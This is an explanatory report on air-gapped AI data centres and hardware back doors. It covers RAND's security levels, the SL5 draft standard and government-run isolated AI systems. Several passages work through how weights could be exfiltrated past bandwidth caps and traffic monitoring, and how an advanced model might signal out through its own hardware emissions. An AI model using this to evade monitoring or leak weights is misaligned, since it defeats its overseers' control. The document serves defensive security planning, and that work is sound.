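# Air-gapped AI compute facilities and the search for hardware back doors

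## What an isolated AI facility contains and where a back door could enter

An air-gapped AI facility is a data centre that trains or runs AI models with no network connection to the outside world. Its builders want to keep a hostile state from stealing or altering the models inside. The most valuable thing in the building is the model weights, a very large file of numbers that is produced by training and holds what the model has learned. A thief who copies the weights has the model and pays only to run it, avoiding the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model.

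An isolated facility can still contain a back door, a hidden way to gain access to a system or control it, because its servers come from outside. Many firms in several countries handle the chips, boards and software before the owner switches the servers on, and someone at any of those firms might add one. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes the supply chain for AI hardware as "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured".

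### Air gaps and logical isolation

The usual American definition of an air gap comes from the glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for the government's most sensitive computers. NIST's *Glossary* draws on that glossary, and CISA's *Glossary Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020) defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that "are not connected physically" and where "any logical connection is not automated", so data crosses only when a person moves it. An air-gapped facility can therefore still take in training data and new software and send out results, but a person decides on each transfer.

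The definition does not mention radio. The CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and issuers of web certificates agree on security rules, discussed the term in 2022, and Ben Wilson suggested inserting "or wirelessly" after "physically". Josefowitz (2022) quotes his proposal in a reply, *Definition of "Air Gapped"*. The omission matters to a builder worried about hardware because a circuit board with a hidden transmitter could send data out of a building whose network plan satisfies the definition.

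Logical isolation is separation by software or configuration on equipment that is still physically connected. An operator might run a secret network and an ordinary one through the same switches and rely on the switches' settings to keep them apart. A wrong setting or a flaw in the switches' software then reconnects them. ND-ISAC, an information-sharing body for American defence contractors, warns that the technology separating the networks can become a high-value target because of its role, and that it adds vulnerabilities of its own. Logical isolation is attractive because it is convenient, and IBM's *What is an air gap?* rates it as easier to keep up to date but less secure than physical separation. IBM also counts it as a type of air gap, which it is not under the definition above, so a buyer has to ask which kind a seller means by "air-gapped".

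Large AI projects can also make it unclear where the air gap runs. Guo and Tomlinson note that developers now train single models across several data centres, and that Microsoft joins its sites with dedicated long-distance fibre. An operator who connected isolated sites this way would have to guard the whole length of the fibre as part of the facility, or encrypt the traffic and rely on the encryption, which would make the isolation logical rather than physical.

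### Inside a rack

Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management. The access zone normally holds the gateway that receives users' requests from the internet. An air-gapped facility instead has a supervised point where staff bring data in and out. The computing zone looks much the same in both kinds of facility, with rows of racks packed with accelerators, the specialised chips (usually GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, announced in 2024, puts 72 accelerators and 36 host processors into one liquid-cooled rack.

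Nearly every part of a rack is a small computer with its own firmware, which is low-level software stored in the device to start and control it.

| Part | What it does | Own firmware? | What a tampered one could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Performs the calculations of training and use | Yes | Read the weights or alter results |
| High-bandwidth memory | Sits in the accelerator's package and holds weights in use | Ordinarily none; the accelerator controls it | Corrupt stored values |
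| Host processor | Starts the server, runs the operating system, feeds the accelerators | Yes (UEFI or BIOS) | Control all software on the server |
| Network card | Links the server to other racks | Yes | Copy or change data in memory |
| Switches | Carry traffic within the rack and between racks | Yes | Copy, divert or drop traffic |
| Storage controller | Manages the drives with training data and saved weights | Yes | Keep hidden copies, alter files |
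| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Lets administrators monitor, restart and repair the server from a distance | Yes | Replace other firmware, cut the power |
| Power supplies | Convert and regulate current | Usually, on a small chip | Shut down or damage the server |
| Cooling controllers | Run pumps, valves and fans | Yes | Overheat the rack |

A back door in the network card would be more useful to an attacker here than in an office computer. Accelerators in a large training run must constantly exchange intermediate results. To save time, AI data centres use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine's network card read and write another machine's memory without involving the other machine's processor. Malicious firmware on the card would have direct access to the memory's contents.

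The BMC is a separate computer on the server's main board that keeps working when the server is off. Over its own management network, it can change the host's start-up settings and install new firmware without the operating system detecting it. Guo and Tomlinson describe how an attacker who controls the BMC can write malicious code into the flash memory chip that holds the host's start-up firmware. The code then runs before the operating system at every start, and it survives wiping or replacing the disk. Researchers have found BMC flaws that can lead to full remote control, so an attacker may not need to plant a back door. An owner who inspects only the operating system and the AI software therefore misses the layers below them. Devices can report on those layers through attestation, a signed statement of the firmware they are running, but the statement is only as trustworthy as the component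 that signs it.

### From chip design to disposal

One form of back door is a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuit made during design or manufacture. Another is an implant, a component or circuit that someone adds to finished equipment. A third is malicious firmware, which changes what a device does without changing its hardware. Which form an attacker can use depends on when in a server's life they can get access to it.

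In the first stage of making an accelerator, engineers describe its circuits in a kind of programming language, license ready-made blocks from other firms, and use commercial software to turn the result into a layout. A disloyal engineer, a supplier of blocks, or someone who has tampered with the layout software could insert a Trojan at this stage, and it would look like a few more lines in an enormous design. Every chip of that model would carry the Trojan, and comparing a chip with the design would not reveal it, because the design itself contains it.

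The foundry, which makes the silicon, receives the layout as a file. Staff there could add or change transistors, and the finished chip would differ from the design only in a tiny area. A packaging plant then mounts the accelerator and its memory side by side in one housing. Someone there could swap or add a piece of silicon, and the lid would hide it from anyone looking at the board.

An alteration made at the board factory, which often belongs to a contractor, can be large enough to see with the naked eye, such as an unexplained component on the wires between the BMC and its flash chip. It can also be a flash chip of the right make with the wrong contents. Next, an integrator fits boards, cards, cables and power supplies into racks and loads the firmware. A technician there could load an altered version, which leaves no visible trace, or fit a cable with electronics in its plug. RAND points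 to a USB cable on public sale for $180 that gives its owner full remote control of a device.

The rack can also be tampered with during shipping. In an interdiction, an intelligence service intercepts the shipment, perhaps with help from the carrier or customs, opens the crate, adds an implant or rewrites firmware, and reseals everything. Only one customer's machines carry the change, so a researcher who examines the same model bought elsewhere will not find it. During installation, contractors and the facility's own staff have access. They could leave a device in a rack, or run a cable from the management network to an office network, which would remove the air gap even if no server were altered.

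Firmware updates continue for as long as the equipment is in use. Manufacturers sign updates digitally, and devices reject files without a valid signature, so an attacker needs the manufacturer's signing key or a way into the system where it builds its software. With either, the attacker could produce a malicious update that looks exactly like a genuine one, and the facility's staff would carry it across the air gap themselves. Refusing updates isn't a solution, because it leaves known flaws unfixed.

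Repairs give an attacker repeated chances to get a back door into the facility. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily, sometimes hourly, so replacement parts arrive steadily. Each part has its own history of design, manufacture and shipping, and an attacker who missed the original delivery can target the spares. Hardware that leaves the facility is also a risk, because a scrapped drive or a card returned under warranty may still hold data that the recycler or manufacturer can try to read. An implant could even have been storing data for years so that it could be recovered this way.

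An attacker must trade reach against precision. A Trojan in a chip's design gets into every chip made from that design and is the hardest to find, but the attacker must commit to it years ahead, without knowing who will buy the chip or what software it will run. Tampering in transit or during repair lets the attacker target a chosen facility using up-to-date knowledge of it, but leaves more for an inspector to find.

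### What a back door is for, and how far isolation helps

An attacker may want to steal data, alter the results of the computation, or disable the equipment. An air gap protects much better against theft than against the other two.

To steal data, a back door has to find it, and something or someone then has to get it past the facility's boundary. The size of model weights is a serious obstacle. RAND put frontier models in the terabytes and said their size should make theft easier to notice or prevent. One terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes a little over two hours to send over an ordinary connection of a billion bits per second. It would take about 250 years over a covert channel of a thousand bits per second, which a faint radio signal from a tampered board might provide.

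Small secrets can leak quickly even through a slow channel. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key can leak in under five minutes. A spy who already has an encrypted copy of the weights from a discarded drive may need only that key. RAND also notes that a model's architecture, the plan of its structure, takes up far less space than the weights, and that an engineer can memorize it and take it out of the facility.

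A back door that alters results does not need to send data out of the facility. The attacker can build in the trigger beforehand, such as a counter reaching a set number, a date, or a particular value in the data. Ordinary testing is unlikely to set it off. If the trigger is one specific 64-bit value, a tester trying a billion random values every second would need nearly 600 years on average to hit it. Staff could even bring the value in with training data from outside, though it would have to survive the facility's processing of that data.

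Natural faults would help hide such a back door. Guo and Tomlinson report that many defective chips pass factory tests and then return wrong answers without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. A chip with a Trojan that spoiled one multiplication in a few billion would look like one of these defective chips. Small disturbances in hardware can do real harm to a model. Guo and Tomlinson cite research showing that Rowhammer, a technique of reading memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their contents, can greatly reduce a model's accuracy when used on GPUs.

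Isolation still makes sabotage harder, because without a connection the attacker cannot watch the effect, correct a mistake or change the plan. To give a model a particular hidden behaviour through the hardware, the attacker would need to know a good deal about the model and its software, and a chip designer's guess from three years earlier would probably be wrong. Degrading the results in general requires much less knowledge.

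Disabling equipment is the simplest use of a back door. A timer in an accelerator can stop it on a set date, and a BMC or a cooling controller can do the same to a whole server or rack. Guo and Tomlinson write that one failed node can halt a training run of several weeks. Operators keep spare machines and save progress often, which works because ordinary failures come a few at a time. But if every unit of a type contained the same timer, they would all stop at once, including the spares.

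### RAND's attackers and security levels

Much of the vocabulary for this subject also comes from RAND's report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including people from government security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at a model's weights. These include guessing passwords, bribery, armed break-in and military takeover. Several apply directly to an isolated building: digital access to air-gapped networks, side-channel attacks (which include reading the signals that equipment gives off unintentionally), and attacks through the equipment an organisation buys.

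RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and worked with the experts to estimate how feasible each vector was for each class. They estimated that eight of the 38 vectors were probably feasible only for the top two classes. An OC5 operation involves roughly 1,000 experts with skills years ahead of public knowledge, takes years, costs up to $1 billion and is supported by a state's infrastructure. Only the most capable governments can mount such operations, and they mount only a handful. OC4 covers those governments' routine operations, which RAND estimates at more than 100 a year.

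Each of the five security levels is the protection a system needs against the attacker class of the same number.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of RAND's measures on hardware and isolation | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Devices with a root of trust, the component from which all other checks start | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Every network device visible and trackable | – |
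| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Security-minded choice of hardware; routine sweeps for unauthorised devices | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Isolated weight storage; hardware limits on the rate of output | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network; formal verification of key hardware; hardware only from in-house or extremely reliable sources | 8 |

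These levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the questions that matter most for an air-gapped facility. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. On the upper levels, some held that SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Their answers on supply-chain attacks also varied widely. RAND called its lists of measures a starting point, not a complete standard. The SL5 draft standard for training facilities is a later attempt to fill that gap at the top level. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and expected that AI companies would need help from the national security community to reach it.

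RAND also limited the work to the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It called the integrity and availability of models important but did not cover them. A facility's security level therefore rates how hard its weights are to steal, not how easily someone could spoil a training run or stop the machines.

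## The SL5 draft standard for an air-gapped training facility

The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn RAND's list of measures for Security Level 5 into requirements for a real facility. Version 0.1 came out in March 2026, and a web edition of 4 June has the same version number and architecture.

### Authors and target date

The Task Force began in March 2025 as a non-profit project at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, lead it and are two of the draft's six authors. *About* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a technical group of 100 people from AI developers, government security work and data centre operators. Security executives from the AI industry advise on direction. Firms that would have to follow the rules therefore helped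 to write them, which brought in practical knowledge but also gave the firms a chance to keep the rules from becoming too burdensome.

The Task Force wants American developers to have the option, by 2028 or 2029, of switching to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It does not ask anyone to adopt SL5 now. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, says that on the present path AI will likely be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

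Version 0.1 covers only measures that a company has to start years ahead: construction, hardware procurement, and building a vetted workforce. Six months is long enough to change software settings, but not to put up a shielded building or add a feature to a chip whose design is finished. The draft contains 43 controls. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 for a much lower security level, designed for companies to put in place within six to twelve months. The SL5 list is shorter only because the Task Force has left the everyday controls for later versions.

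The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Each entry reprints NIST's text and adds the SL5 requirements. Later versions will build on Impact Level 6, the American defence department's rules for cloud companies that handle secret information. An online *SL5 Control Catalog* also starts from Impact Level 6 and includes extra sets of controls for owners who regard the AI itself as a possible insider threat, or who distrust the firms constructing the building.

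AI companies are well short of SL5, according to two accounts, neither of which is a published audit. Thiergart (2025), in the conference talk *Security*, guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report in which two unnamed people put both companies at or just below level 3.

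### A network inside a network

Developers build, train and use their protected models on the SL5 Network, which has no connection to outside networks. It can extend over several sites, including other data centres and offices in a city such as San Francisco. All its equipment, and every screen that gives access to it, must be in a Red Zone, a physically hardened area. A Black Zone is an area with no network path to the protected information. One building can contain both kinds of zone.

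The SL5 Network contains Weight Enclaves, smaller networks for the machines that handle weights directly. Training, fine-tuning and inference (running a finished model to get answers) all happen there. Researchers who study a model's inner workings also need an enclave. Each enclave must fit into one facility. A company can have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network. Any data too large for an enclave's slow outgoing line has to travel on encrypted drives.

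An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody can open an interactive session there. Researchers try things out on the wider SL5 Network, where unreviewed code can run in confined machines with few privileges. The Task Force has automated research particularly in mind. A protected model in the enclave could design an experiment and write its code, which would then run outside the enclave.

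Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in series, from different makers. If one maker's device has a flaw or a back door, an eavesdropper still has to break the other's encryption. Private companies must use devices that meet level 3 of the American standard FIPS 140-3. Government contractors can get stronger ones certified by the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Task Force has not settled whether the commercial grade is good enough. Using two devices in series also makes the link less reliable, because a secure encryptor should block traffic when it fails, so a failure in either one can cut the sites off from each other.

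The Task Force calls both the SL5 Network and the enclaves air-gapped. This stretches the American government's definition, because an enclave exchanges code, questions and answers with its surroundings over a live connection, without a person carrying each message across. Where sites depend on encryptors to keep their traffic separate, the isolation is logical rather than physical. The design is effectively a large closed network with a very limited connection to the weights.

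### Screening of incoming data

Training requires data from outside, and an attacker could plant examples in it that give the finished model a hidden behaviour (data poisoning) or text that tricks a model into ignoring its rules. The draft requires a company to hold all external data in a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, while automated detectors check it. The rule covers text, images, audio, video, code and configuration files. Flagged data goes into quarantine for human review, though a company with too much of it may have people review only a sample.

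The detectors for poisoned data are the weak point. In its *Security Architecture Overview*, the SL5 Task Force concedes that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and it asks companies to invest in research. It also requires them to record which version of a detector checked which data, so that they can scan old data again when detectors improve. Rescanning is useful before training, but once a model has learned from poisoned data, a better detector can only reveal that the model is suspect.

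### The cap on outgoing data

The draft's main defence against theft relies on the size of the weights. A hardware device limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so an attacker who controls the enclave's computers, and whom nobody has noticed, still has to wait. The wait is the size of the weights divided by the rate of the line:

time = size / rate

A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up 8 × 10^12 bits, or one terabyte, if each parameter is stored in 8 bits. Sending the weights over a line that carries one million bits per second (1 Mbit/s) would take 8 million seconds, about 93 days. At 10,000 bits per second (10 kbit/s), it would take 800 million seconds, about 25 years.

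The same line also has to carry the model's useful output. A token of English text is roughly four characters, or 32 bits without compression, so 1 Mbit/s allows about 31,000 tokens per second and 10 kbit/s allows about 310. The table shows the output each cap allows and the time a thief would need.

| | 1 Mbit/s | 100 kbit/s | 10 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output allowed per day | 2.7 billion tokens | 270 million tokens | 27 million tokens |
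| Theft of 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits | 93 days | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| The same at 4 bits | 46 days | 1.3 years | 13 years |
| The same at 2 bits | 23 days | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| Theft of 100 billion parameters at 4 bits | 4.6 days | 46 days | 1.3 years |

Even the slowest of these lines carries about 20 million words a day, roughly what 56 people could read at 250 words a minute, day and night. That is plenty for a research team that reads the model's answers, but tight for automated research, in which programs exchange large amounts of text that no person reads. The Task Force suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending the answers out, or sending out only an experiment plan for weaker models in the wider network to carry out.

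A thief can halve the wait by compressing the weights from 8 bits per parameter to 4, often with little loss of quality. A thief who also got round the rule on signed code could use the enclave's own accelerators to train a smaller imitation of the model and steal that, as in the last row of the table. An owner should therefore base the cap on the smallest version an enemy would still want rather than on the size of the file on disk. A cap of about 25 kbit/s would make stealing a 4-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model take five years, and would allow 68 million tokens a day.

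Keeping the same model in several enclaves can speed up its theft, because each enclave can leak a different part. Ten enclaves leaking a tenth each at 10 kbit/s would lose the 8-bit weights in two and a half years. Monitoring can slow the theft. If a thief on a 1 Mbit/s line can hide stolen data in only 1% of the traffic without alerting anyone, the theft takes 25 years rather than 93 days.

Version 0.1 gives the method but no bandwidth threshold. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* lists the threshold as unsettled because it depends on the model's size and on the attacker. The Task Force also limits the method to cases where the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave the facility. In other cases, a company needs some other control.

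The cap does not protect small secrets, and Thiergart points out that the methods behind a model may amount to a few lines of code. Stolen data would at first reach only the wider SL5 Network, which has no outside connection. But an accomplice there could collect the weights piece by piece for months, then carry them out on a single drive.

### The building and its shielding

For the building, the draft relies on ICD 705, the American intelligence agencies' directive on rooms that hold their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form one continuous barrier, which ducts and pipes may not weaken. Soundproofing stops people outside from overhearing conversations. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and they must not open and must be shielded against radio and light. Staff come in through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking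 doors that keeps anyone from slipping in behind them. Guards must answer an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is in the open, or within 15 if it is in locked containers. Locking a rack in a safe is impractical when it is in constant use, so the 5-minute limit seems to be the relevant one for a data centre.

The draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing devices from a Red Zone, and staff must remove or disable the wireless parts of any equipment there. These rules cover radio, which the official definition of an air gap does not mention. They do not deal with a transmitter that nobody knows about, or with emanations, the signals that equipment gives off unintentionally, so the draft also requires shielding around the whole Red Zone and filters on the power supply, where changes in the current can reveal what a computer is doing.

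Systems in an enclave that process protected models need a second shield around the rack. It must weaken signals by 100 decibels (dB) at all frequencies from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, a figure that comes from an NSA specification. Every 10 dB cuts a signal's power to a tenth, so 100 dB cuts it by a factor of ten billion. The range includes the frequencies of Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, which a hidden transmitter might well use. The shield is also meant to block messages from an advanced model that sends them by varying the electromagnetic emissions of its own hardware. It does not stop heat or sound, which researchers have also used to get data across air gaps.

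Cables carrying enclave traffic out of a Red Zone must run through a hardened or alarmed conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted. The ordinary rules for intelligence rooms require this only for unencrypted traffic.

The Task Force has not yet decided whether racks need the full 100 dB, or whether an enclave should have its own racks, room or building. It lets a company apply only some of ICD 705, depending on whether the company wants to prevent only theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage, theft of research ideas and uncontrolled action by the AI.

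### Vetting and two-person access

The draft assigns every job to one of five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how close the job brings someone to the weights or critical equipment.

| Tier | Main obligations | Vetting |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring | Disclosure form; periodic criminal-record checks |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | Disclosure form; closer monitoring |
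| SenL-4 | Notice of travel; agreement to two-person rules | Also interviews with the person and referees |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians of weights; restrictions after leaving the job | As SenL-4, with intensive monitoring |

The disclosure form is a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest.

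Even a SenL-5 employee may not act alone. Two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times, and sensitive commands need two approvals. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce the two-person rule by splitting a cryptographic key between them. An enemy then has to recruit two insiders instead of one. The rule is less useful against a technician who fits an altered part, because the second person would have to notice the alteration.

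### What the accelerators must do

The Task Force assumes that an attacker may take over the host processor and its software, so it wants each accelerator in an enclave to protect the weights without relying on the host.

| Required feature | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Built-in root of trust, with an identity key from the factory | The chip can prove which chip it is, and the host cannot read its keys |
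| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls | The host cannot read the weights, even with full administrator rights |
| Encrypted links between chips | A tap on a cable inside the rack yields nothing readable |
| Refusal of firmware without the manufacturer's signature | The host cannot install a malicious version |
| Attestation | Others can check the chip's identity and firmware before sending it data |
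| Refusal of unsigned programs | The host cannot run code of its own on the weights |
| Tamper protection for the computing cores and memory | An attacker with physical access cannot easily read weights in use, when they are unencrypted |

Current chips do only part of this. According to the SL5 Task Force, Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area inside the host's processor to isolate memory and check code, so they do not control their own defences. Manufacturers also do not promise that their chips will resist physical attacks. An air-gapped facility has guards, but insiders and repair technicians are still a risk.

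Commercial chips also lack protection against what the Task Force calls composition attacks. A host that can run only approved operations can still control their order. It might extract weights without running any forbidden code, by using one approved operation to copy them to another place in memory and a second to send out the contents of that place. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the accelerator's firmware checks that operations come in an approved order. The other remedy is to merge many operations into one larger program, which the company checks as a whole and the host cannot rearrange. This requires nothing from the chip maker but makes the company's software harder to write.

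Manufacturers need years to develop such features, and a buyer has to ask for them before the design goes to the factory. The Task Force doubts whether suitable accelerators will be ready by the time companies need them. Other security experts also rank this kind of protection highly. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports rankings by leaders in industry, government and civil society, who placed hardware protection for models in use fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth.

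All these features still require trusting the accelerator's maker. If someone misused the maker's signing key to approve malicious firmware, attestation would correctly report that the chip was running signed firmware. The SL5 draft standard also acknowledges that someone who can alter the chip during manufacturing can install a back door that bypasses all the other mechanisms.

### Checks on the hardware supply chain

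The draft offers much less protection against such a back door. Six of its nine supply-chain controls and four of its five acquisition controls consist mainly of instructions to follow NIST SP 800-161, a general guide to supply-chain risk. Under that guide, the company should keep an inventory of suppliers, pass its security requirements down to subcontractors, and use several suppliers where the market allows. It should also inspect critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, for example with X-rays and electrical tests. The draft does not name the components or set a standard for passing.

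Before accepting a delivery, the company runs the only test written specifically for accelerators on a sample of the chips. It checks that the host cannot read isolated memory, that attestation gives valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. The Task Force sets no sample size, and a small sample could easily miss a few altered chips in a large delivery. Testing every chip would not solve the problem either, because the test only shows whether these security features work, and they would still work in a chip with a hardware Trojan that waits for a trigger.

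For accelerators, the Task Force drops RAND's SL5 requirements for formal verification (mathematical proof that a design meets its specification) and for in-house or extremely reliable sources, although changing suppliers is the kind of measure that takes years. Thiergart explained in 2025 that there is no time to move the supply chain to the United States, so other controls have to compensate.

This trade-off is reasonable for preventing theft. A compromised accelerator in an enclave would have great difficulty getting a terabyte of weights to its makers, because it sits in a shielded rack behind a slow outgoing line, on a network with no outside connection. These measures protect poorly against sabotage, which needs no outgoing line. Thiergart herself expects sabotage to become more tempting as rival countries' AI programmes draw level, since a setback at the wrong moment could make one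 side lose the lead for good.

### Objections and the Task Force's replies

Researchers would work more slowly under these rules, as Thiergart accepts. In her talk she argued that government clearances take too long for the AI industry, that the strict compartments of secret programmes would reduce productivity too much, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. The draft addresses these problems with its two-part network and its city offices. People can try out ideas quickly in the wider SL5 Network, and only code that touches the weights has to be tested and signed.

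But the access rules undo part of this answer. Anyone who uses the SL5 Network has to sit in a Red Zone, and only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort. As written, a programmer with a lower clearance who wants to try an idea in the wider network needs a SenL-5 colleague alongside all day. The company must either clear most of its researchers to the tier meant for custodians of weights or use its custodians as escorts. A separate rule for offices that hold no weights would help, but it would let less thoroughly vetted people into rooms connected to the enclaves.

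The SL5 Network is for internal use, so a company could not sell internet access to a model inside it. To sell access from an ordinary data centre, the company would have to keep a second copy of the weights there, and a thief would target that copy. Thiergart lists whether customers could use SL5 models at all among the unsolved problems. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a separate design for running finished models, with fixed software and limited connections, and recommends it mainly for national security and emergency response.

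Training one model across several sites may become impossible. The sites have to exchange updates to the model's parameters, and a full set of updates can be as large as the model. Over a 1 Mbit/s line, a single exchange for the trillion-parameter model would take 93 days. A courier bringing a one-terabyte drive every day would average about 93 Mbit/s, but developers who train across sites today exchange data much more often than once a day. The Task Force mentions daily exchange by drive as a speculative way to do reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. It also asks for evidence on whether long-distance links with several encryptors could withstand attacks by a state, and says that such evidence might change the requirement.

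Private vetting is weaker than the government's. A company can use only records it can lawfully access, and an intelligence service preparing a false identity would know which records those are. The company also can't simply apply for government clearances. RAND explains that an applicant needs a sponsoring government agency and official duties that require access to classified information, and most AI researchers have no such duties. Many researchers are also not American citizens, and Thiergart says that companies could not replace them. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely an employer can monitor its staff. The Task Force calls its tiers the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance system, but leaves open whether they are strong enough.

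Certification raises a similar difficulty because the company certifies its own building. The government accredits the rooms that its intelligence agencies use, but the draft leaves certification to the company's chief security officer or site security manager, whose employer has spent a great deal on the building and wants to open it. The Task Force lists the value of self-certification as an open question.

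Government help would ease both problems. The Task Force suggests that companies could get better vetting through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report that defined SL5, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and proposes a national effort to reach that level.

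## Isolated systems governments run, and RAND's stricter design

American government agencies already run commercial AI models on isolated networks. Most of what the public knows about these systems comes from suppliers' announcements and officials' remarks to reporters. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses military records that The Intercept, a news site, had to sue to get.

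These agencies isolate AI mainly to protect the questions and documents that users put into a model, whereas a developer following the SL5 draft would do it to protect the model itself. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a paper from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, argues that AI should be air-gapped because a cloud provider can see everything its clients ask. It cites Samsung, whose proprietary source code leaked through ChatGPT. The paper also lists hidden biases and prompt injection among the dangers of cloud models, but isolation does little about either. An imported model keeps its biases, and instructions hidden in a document can still affect the model after someone carries the document across the gap.

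### Systems in use

Microsoft built one of the first such systems, a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 for the American intelligence agencies. William Chappell, a chief technology officer at Microsoft, told Bloomberg in May 2024 that the work had taken 18 months. The agencies still had to test and accredit the system. The copy was static, so it could read documents but did not learn from them.

Google sells an isolated system called Distributed Cloud air-gapped, which consists of racks that customers install on their own premises and can administer without contacting Google. Google made its Gemini models generally available on it in 2025. In January of that year, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons.

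| System | Operator | Isolation | Hardware | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 for intelligence agencies | Microsoft | No internet; a network for government users only | AI supercomputer in Iowa, overhauled for the purpose | About 10,000 people in principle |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped | The customer, Google or a contractor | No connection to Google or the internet | Racks with Nvidia accelerators | Whoever the customer admits |
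| OpenAI model on Venado | Los Alamos | Classified laboratory network | 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each a host processor joined to an accelerator | Researchers from three national laboratories |
| Planned training on classified data | Not announced | Accredited data centres | Not announced | Company staff only in rare cases, with a clearance |

Isolated government networks can be very large, like the American classified networks that connect offices and bases all over the world. A model on such a network has no path to the internet, but the long-distance lines depend on encryption, as in the SL5 draft, and far more people use the network's terminals than would work in one building.

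The number of suppliers is growing. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, and adds that the deals may not have changed much for Amazon and Microsoft, which had long worked on classified networks. The hardware is less varied. The Tech Portal's *US Defense Department signs contracts with Nvidia, Microsoft and AWS* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon provide much of the government's cloud infrastructure and that Nvidia is the dominant maker of accelerators, so a flaw or back door in an Nvidia chip could affect several of these systems at once, whichever company's model they run.

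Anthropic is missing from the list because of a dispute with the Pentagon. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons or to watch Americans, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be able to use it for anything the Pentagon considered lawful. Hegseth then sought to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Newsmax describes as a protection against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. Because the label arose from a dispute over terms of use, it is not evidence of tampering.

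The dispute also suggests that changing a model on classified networks takes roughly seven months under political pressure. OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude there in March 2026, and in September *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the migration as fast-tracked and close to its end. Approval can be slow even for unclassified work. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports months of security testing before the Pentagon allowed an OpenAI product for that work.

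Costs are harder to establish. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, but these covered a wide range of prototypes and do not show how much isolation adds to the price of a system.

### Training on classified data

Until now, models on classified networks have processed secret material but have not been trained on it. The Pentagon wants to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays an MIT Technology Review report based on a defence official's account. A copy of the model would go to an accredited data centre that holds the data, and the Pentagon would still own the data. Officials first want to test how well models perform with unclassified material, such as commercial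 satellite images.

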